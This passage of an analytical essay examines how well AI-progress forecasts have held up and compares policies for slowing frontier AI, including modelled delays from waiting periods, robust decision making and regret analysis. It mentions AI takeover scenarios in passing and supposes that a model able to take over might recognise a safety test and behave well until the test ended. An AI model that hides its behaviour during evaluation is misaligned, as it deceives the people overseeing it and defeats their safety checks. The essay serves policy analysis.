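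### Todd's scorecard

Surprises like this have been common. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
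| Time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

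Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the score was 40.7. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60 percent, and the score was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, the test of hacking ability that Murray and colleagues used in their cybercrime models, where the forecast was 20 points too low. A risk model that relied on such a forecast would have assumed that attackers had much weaker AI than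 they did.

One fast trend in AI capability lies behind most of the misses on Todd's list, so they are closer to one large error than to five independent ones. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. People can be right about AI's effects on the world while badly underestimating its abilities, and the opposite could happen too. A catastrophe would be an effect on the world, so a good record of forecasting test scores is only indirect evidence that someone can forecast one.

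### Naam and the gap between tests and work

A forecast can also match its target perfectly even when the target is a poor measure of what matters. Naam makes this objection to time horizons in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Internal data suggest that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long.

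Some of this gap was predictable, because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a gap of three or four times unexplained.

The benchmark itself is also imprecise. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had attempted only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) adds that different conventions for timing people could change a time horizon by more than a quarter. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are almost four doublings apart. If a doubling takes four months, that is about 15 months of progress, so this measurement could not distinguish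 between forecasts a year apart.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 20 months at the same pace. Naam accepts this and relies more on the finding that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark between June and October. But that finding covers only four months, and a changing mix of tasks may distort it. When OpenAI first published such data in September, it warned that they "can be hard to interpret" (quoted in Gear Live, 2026).

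The strongest reply is that AI can speed up research a great deal without working alone. Gear Live also reports that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An agent that needs such help fails a test of independence but still saves its user most of a day. Measuring progress directly, as METR did at Anthropic, is a better way to find out whether research is speeding up.

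OpenAI has since published its own evidence about progress, in the form of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. The researcher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, so the cause of the faster progress is less certain than the faster progress itself.

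Naam's data remain a serious problem for one part of the November forecast. A superhuman AI researcher would have to work without human help, and AI that needs someone to step in during most long tasks is not close to that. If the forecast for 2027 is right, the length of real tasks that AI completes alone should grow much faster over the next few months than it did between June and October. OpenAI's next release of data could therefore provide clear evidence for or against the forecast.

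### World3 and COVID-19

Two older models of disaster have been tested for longer. World3, the system dynamics model behind *The Limits to Growth*, simulated population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In its standard run, growth continued into the 21st century, then collapsed as resources ran short. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex added steady improvements in technology to the equations, and the collapse receded or disappeared.

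The data since then have not settled the argument. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that 30 years of figures had followed the standard run closely. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with later data and several versions of the scenario. The best matches were a version with twice the natural resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. Both fitted because the scenarios hardly diverge before about 2020. Fifty years of good predictions therefore tested the model's account of growth, which its critics mostly shared, but not its account of collapse.

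Epidemic models had far more data. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London simulated the spread of COVID-19 among individual people in households, schools and workplaces. They estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody changed their behaviour. Programmers criticised the code as badly written, which was a complaint about verification. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then reran the code and reproduced the main results.

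Nobody could check the prediction of 510,000 deaths directly, because governments closed schools and people stayed at home. The same problem arises whenever people act on a warning. But researchers could check individual assumptions in the model. The team had assumed that about 0.9 percent of infected people would die, and antibody surveys later gave nearly the same figure for the first wave in England.

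Short-term forecasts of COVID-19 deaths could be tested directly, and dozens of American teams submitted them every week. The average of the models was more reliable than almost any single one. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for those one week ahead, even though forecasters understood the disease's basic mechanism and had new deaths to count every day. Models of AI progress have weaker theory and far fewer observations behind them, so there is no reason to expect their errors to grow more slowly.

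### From a good record to a later catastrophe

Suppose two models both predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but one gives a 5 percent chance that AI then takes over and the other gives 75 percent. If the researcher arrives on time, both models have predicted correctly, and someone who thought them equally credible beforehand should still think so. Observations can distinguish between models only where their predictions differ, and these two differ only about what happens after the researcher arrives. World3's scenarios similarly share a path up to the point that matters.

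A forecaster's general skill may not carry over either. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Policy questions are harder still, because they are about causes. Governments would probably pause AI development when it looked most dangerous, so catastrophe might be more likely in worlds with a pause even if pausing always reduced the risk. A forecaster who predicted that association correctly could still give disastrous advice by treating it as a reason not to pause.

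Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that these probabilities, unlike almost every other forecast that policymakers see, do not come from a validated model or method. This is true of the overall probability of catastrophe, and no record of predicting benchmark scores will validate it. But some of the steps between a capable AI and a catastrophe can be tested now, as the death rate could be for COVID-19.

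Gan's model, for example, assumes that each month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent. Nobody can observe that hazard, but before training its next model, a company could publish a prediction of how often the new model will break rules in a fixed set of monitored tasks, then count the violations. If methods that worked on older models repeatedly failed on newer ones, this would cast doubt on Gan's assumption long before any catastrophe. Continued success would be weaker evidence, because a model capable of taking over might recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

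## Comparing policies when the model itself is uncertain

Companies and governments have to choose policies long before tests could show which model is right. They face deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities to put into it. Roulette is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone accepts the same odds. People who argue about slowing AI down disagree on whether automated research would keep accelerating, how much a month of safety research achieves, and how closely China would follow the United States.

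A single best forecast is a poor guide when the model itself is uncertain. An official who thinks a slow takeoff is 60 percent likely, and plans only for that, may have no useful plan for the dangerous 40 percent of cases. Averaging forecasts can be worse, because if half the experts expect takeoff to last one year and half expect nine, a plan for five years suits neither group. Experts who share a model can still disagree, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did when their 90 percent dates for an automated coder fell 40 years apart.

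### Six weeks, 14 days and 60 days

Anthropic recently made a decision of this kind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei (2026) announced these steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also outlines a law for all frontier companies. The law would require risk assessments, testing, embedded outside evaluators and a longer waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

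Within two days, two posts had estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's results for all of them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model to study the waiting periods.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
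|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
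| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The training delay and the waiting periods have such different effects because the delay happens once, while a waiting period applies to every new AI model. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the training delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have discovered since November, which makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay. During each waiting period, researchers continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. One wait therefore slows research only a little, but the losses add up as AI does more of the research.

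A simplified calculation shows how they add up. Suppose the pace of progress depends on the AI that researchers may use, and that this AI is always L days older than the newest one. If the pace rises by a factor of G over the course of takeoff, the lost time is approximately

L × ln(G).

With a tenfold rise in pace, ln(G) is 2.3, so the formula gives a delay of 32 days for a 14-day wait and 138 days for a 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock's figures are close, at 37 and 126 days. The formula also explains why Lifland's delays are longer for the later milestone, since the pace has risen further by then. The formula overstates the effect of long waits, because slower progress leaves the older AI less far behind. In Gould and Bostock's results, a wait 4.3 times as long produces a delay only 3.4 times as long.

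The two posts largely agree once we account for their different milestones, because superintelligence comes after AI that can do white-collar work. Both rely on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, takes a cruder approach and assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six full waits of 14 days would total 84 days. That is more than twice the simulated delay, because adding the waits in full assumes that research stops during each one.

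In the figures for the 60–90-day wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland also assumes that the 14-day wait lasts throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

Even so, the delays fall short of Amodei's own goal. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A 60-day wait produces a delay of about a third of a year, or 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, because each added day of waiting adds less delay.

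### What the days are worth

None of these estimates measures safety. Some benefits of a delay do not depend on when a milestone arrives. The Straits Times reports that the training delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The estimate of 2 to 3 days does not include this benefit.

In Gan's single-lab model, each month of safety research cuts later hazard by 8 percent, which gives one way to convert days of delay into changes in risk. If the whole delay came before the dangerous period, 37 days would lower the risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75 to 71 percent, and 126 days would lower it to 62 percent. If safety research were half as productive, 126 days would lower it only to 69 percent. The actual benefit would be smaller in either case, because a waiting period adds delay gradually during takeoff, when some of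 the danger has already passed. Lifland is more pessimistic about what a few months can achieve and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

The value of a delay also depends on rivals. If Anthropic waits and an equally advanced competitor does not, superintelligence could arrive just as soon. A law requiring the delay would solve this problem within the United States but not abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work, for example by training on the outputs of American models. A delay of 126 days would use up about 60 percent of a seven-month lead if China kept its present pace.

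China would probably slow down too, because it would have fewer American advances to learn from. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute, or on the use of AI in research, to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped altogether. A waiting period that covers only internal research might slow China less than these estimates suggest, because a company could release a model to the public, and so to Chinese labs, before its own researchers were allowed to use it.

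### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, developed robust decision making for comparing policies when the model itself is uncertain. Analysts look for a policy that does tolerably well in most plausible worlds, rather than the best policy for the most likely one.

Analysts begin by listing the policies, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the model that connects them. For AI, the policies might include no restriction, a 60-day wait and a pause. The uncertainties might include how much research speeds up, how productive safety research is, and how much rivals depend on American work.

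The analysts then run every policy through thousands of combinations of these uncertainties, much as in a Monte Carlo simulation. But they choose the combinations to cover the plausible range, including ones that most experts consider unlikely, so the share of runs in which a policy fails is not its probability of failure.

Next, the analysts search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails. A water agency in Southern California used the method and found that its long-term plan became very costly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, less of it soaked into the groundwater, and climate change cut the supply of imported water, all at the same time. Managers could watch for that combination without agreeing on how likely it was.

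The same search works for a 60-day wait. Suppose the wait counts as a failure if it lowers later hazard by less than a quarter. With Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research and the approximate formula for lost time, the wait succeeds if the pace of research rises at least 5.5-fold during takeoff. If productivity is half that figure, the pace has to rise about 30-fold. The wait therefore fails when takeoff is gentle or safety research is unproductive. A gentle takeoff is less worrying because it leaves more time to respond. If safety research is unproductive, a longer wait might help, or the money might do more good elsewhere.

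In the last step, the analysts change the policies to deal with the failures and run everything again. They often end up with an adaptive policy, such as a short wait that lengthens automatically if research speeds up.

One way to compare the results is by regret, the difference between a policy's loss in a given world and the loss from the best policy for that world. The table uses invented losses on a scale from 0 to 100, which combine the danger from AI with the benefits lost by delaying it. Regret is in brackets.

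| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff, rival depends on US work | Fast takeoff, independent rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 (0) | 60 (40) | 50 (0) | 40 |
| Long pause by the US alone | 30 (25) | 20 (0) | 70 (20) | 25 |
| Adjustable wait | 10 (5) | 35 (15) | 55 (5) | 15 |

The adjustable wait is not the best policy in any of the worlds in the table, so anyone who planned for a single world would reject it. But it is never more than 15 points worse than the best choice. Anyone who puts the chance of the middle world between 17 and 50 percent should expect the smallest loss from the adjustable wait, whatever probabilities they give the other two. Two people can therefore disagree a great deal about these probabilities and still choose the same policy.

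Regret depends on which policies are on the list, and this is a serious weakness. Suppose the analysts add an international agreement with losses of 25, 25 and 5. The best possible loss in the third world drops from 50 to 5, so the largest regret rises to 45 for full speed and 50 for the adjustable wait. Full speed now looks better than the wait, although neither policy has changed. If no such agreement is available, including it makes the comparison of the available policies misleading.

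The losses also depend on value judgments that no model can supply. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a heart patient who must weigh the risk of dying in surgery against the risk that accumulates each day without it. Someone with a disease that advanced AI might cure could reasonably assign a much higher loss to a long pause than a healthy person would.

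### Robust decision making for AI

Advocates of robust decision making have proposed using it for AI governance. They suggest building an agent-based model of developers, users and regulators, running it through tens of thousands of scenarios, and searching for policies that perform well across them on several measures of success. Their examples, on fairness in AI systems and on existential risk, are sketches of the agents and rules, with no simulation results.

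Work on pacing comes closer in some respects. The AI Futures Project compared several policies under both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median parameters, and Gan reran policies under different levels of risk. Each study varies a few assumptions at a time within one model. A full analysis would vary many together, including the model's equations, and report where each policy fails. The AI Futures Project has put a policy explorer online, so part of the software needed already exists.

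Other proposals use similar reasoning without a simulation. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) looks for measures that have clear benefits or few drawbacks even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. It also excludes measures that would systematically disadvantage cautious labs and countries. Its recommendations include giving the government more information about automated research and developing ways to verify international agreements. Such measures are easy to defend in almost any scenario, but many of them are preparatory, and a government that adopted them would still have to decide whether to slow AI down.

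felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends slowing progress with measures that a government can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. Nobody knows when the critical period will come, and a pause that ends before then may add no time to that period, or even shorten it. However, companies would lobby to loosen adjustable measures, and a government might react too late.

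The AI Futures Project's proposed age limit needs less adjustment. Under it, companies could use an AI for research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This would slow progress most in a fast takeoff, where the risk is greatest, and have little effect if AI contributes little to research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the rule.

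### When an error cancels out and when it does not

Defenders of uncertain models often say that the models rank policies more reliably than they predict dates, which is true when an error affects all the policies alike. If a model predicts a superhuman AI researcher two years too early both with and without a waiting period, subtracting one date from the other removes the error. An error in G does not cancel in this way, but it changes the estimates for a 14-day and a 60-day wait by about the same factor, so the longer wait gains more time whether the pace rises threefold or fiftyfold. Gan's common rule likewise remained much safer than a race when the assumed full-speed risk fell from 75 to 25 percent.

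The comparison between Anthropic's two measures is less secure. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, a 14-day wait throughout takeoff gains about ten times as much time as the six-week training delay. Under the simplified formula, the wait stays ahead as long as the pace of research rises by more than about 20 percent, so doubts about the speed of takeoff hardly affect the ranking. But the ranking also depends on the assumption that later research can make up some of the lost training time. If it could make up none, the training delay would gain the full 42 days, and the wait would match it only if the pace rose 20-fold. An error in this assumption would affect only the training delay, so it could reverse the ranking.

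The way the model treats training may be a weakness. It multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by its current software efficiency, so a new algorithm immediately improves the best AI as if the company had used it in every past training run. The post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* examines how this changes the estimated effects of a tenfold cut in a company's research compute (experiments, AI researchers and training).

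A modeller could represent a tenfold cut in compute by dividing past training compute by ten. The company's best AI would then suddenly become much worse, even though the company would still have it, so the modelled slowdown would be too large. Alternatively, the modeller could reduce only new training compute. Better software would then keep improving the existing AI with little extra compute, so progress would slow by half at most, which is too little.

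The post corrects this by applying each algorithm only to the training that comes after its discovery. With β for how quickly ideas get harder to find and ζ for how strongly research depends on compute, the revised equations imply that a tenfold cut makes progress slower by a factor of

10^((ζ + β)/(1 + β)).

If ζ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the factor is 6. The post's simulations also give about 6, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8.

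This correction can change which policy looks better. Suppose a stretch of takeoff would last 12 months at full speed, and a hypothetical rule on the use of AI in research would extend it to 36 months. If the compute cut only halves the speed of progress, the stretch lasts 24 months, so the rule slows takeoff more. With the corrected equations, the cut extends the stretch to 72 months, twice as long as under the rule.

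Assuming a different source of progress can change the ranking even more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the compute used for experiments as the input to algorithmic progress. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Because AI labour is not a separate input in such a model, a waiting period that leaves compute unchanged would have no effect. A government choosing between a waiting period and a limit on compute should therefore test both policies in both kinds of model.

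Rankings can also depend on which part of takeoff matters most. The AI Futures Project compared its nine-month age limit with a rule requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Progress is faster under the age limit than under the compute rule at lower capability levels, and slower at higher ones. Someone who wants more time before AI can automate research might prefer the compute rule, while someone worried about the last steps to superintelligence might prefer the age limit. The AI Futures Project considers time late in takeoff more valuable, because the danger is greater then and more capable AI can help with safety research.

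### False precision

The figure of 126 days is more precise than current knowledge supports. By the simplified formula, a 60-day wait would cause a delay of about 66 days if the pace of research rose threefold during takeoff and 235 days if it rose fiftyfold. A range of two to eight months would better reflect the uncertainty, and even that assumes the model has the right structure. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model for *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its forecast for the full automation of coding moved by three to five years. Errors of that size may largely cancel when an analyst compares two runs of the same model, but nobody has shown that they cancel to within a few days. Lifland rounds most of the results to weeks or months and warns that they are medians of wide distributions.

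Exact figures can also lend authority to a view that someone already held. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, and it built the model in which Anthropic's measures have only a modest effect. This does not make the results wrong, and Lifland's description of the 14-day wait as "non-negligible" is more favourable than the verdict Häggström reached without a simulation. But modellers who expect a small effect have less reason to look for mistakes when they get that result, and readers can rarely tell how many versions of a model were tried. Publishing results from several model structures would help, as would letting an opponent choose some of the parameters.

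Epstein's defence of explicit models applies here, because anyone who compares policies without an explicit model relies on an unstated one. Amodei's claim about "an extra year or two" assumes some unstated relationship between time and safety. Gould and Bostock could compare a 60-day wait with that goal only because they had an explicit model to run. The unstated model that Qian describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* has worse consequences. People in Washington said that the United States would be more comfortable with pacing if it were further ahead of China, but none could say clearly how far ahead would be enough. Without a stated threshold, officials can justify racing indefinitely. An explicit threshold, such as a nine-month lead, might be wrong, but critics could dispute it and officials could check whether the country had reached it.

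This defence justifies writing assumptions down, but not giving the output more weight than the assumptions deserve. One useful check is whether a recommendation would change if the model's output did. Lifland's view that a waiting period does more than a single training delay depends on the simulations. The recommendation to pause AI research depends instead on the judgment that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so Lifland could recommend the same pause whether a 60-day wait gained two days or five months.
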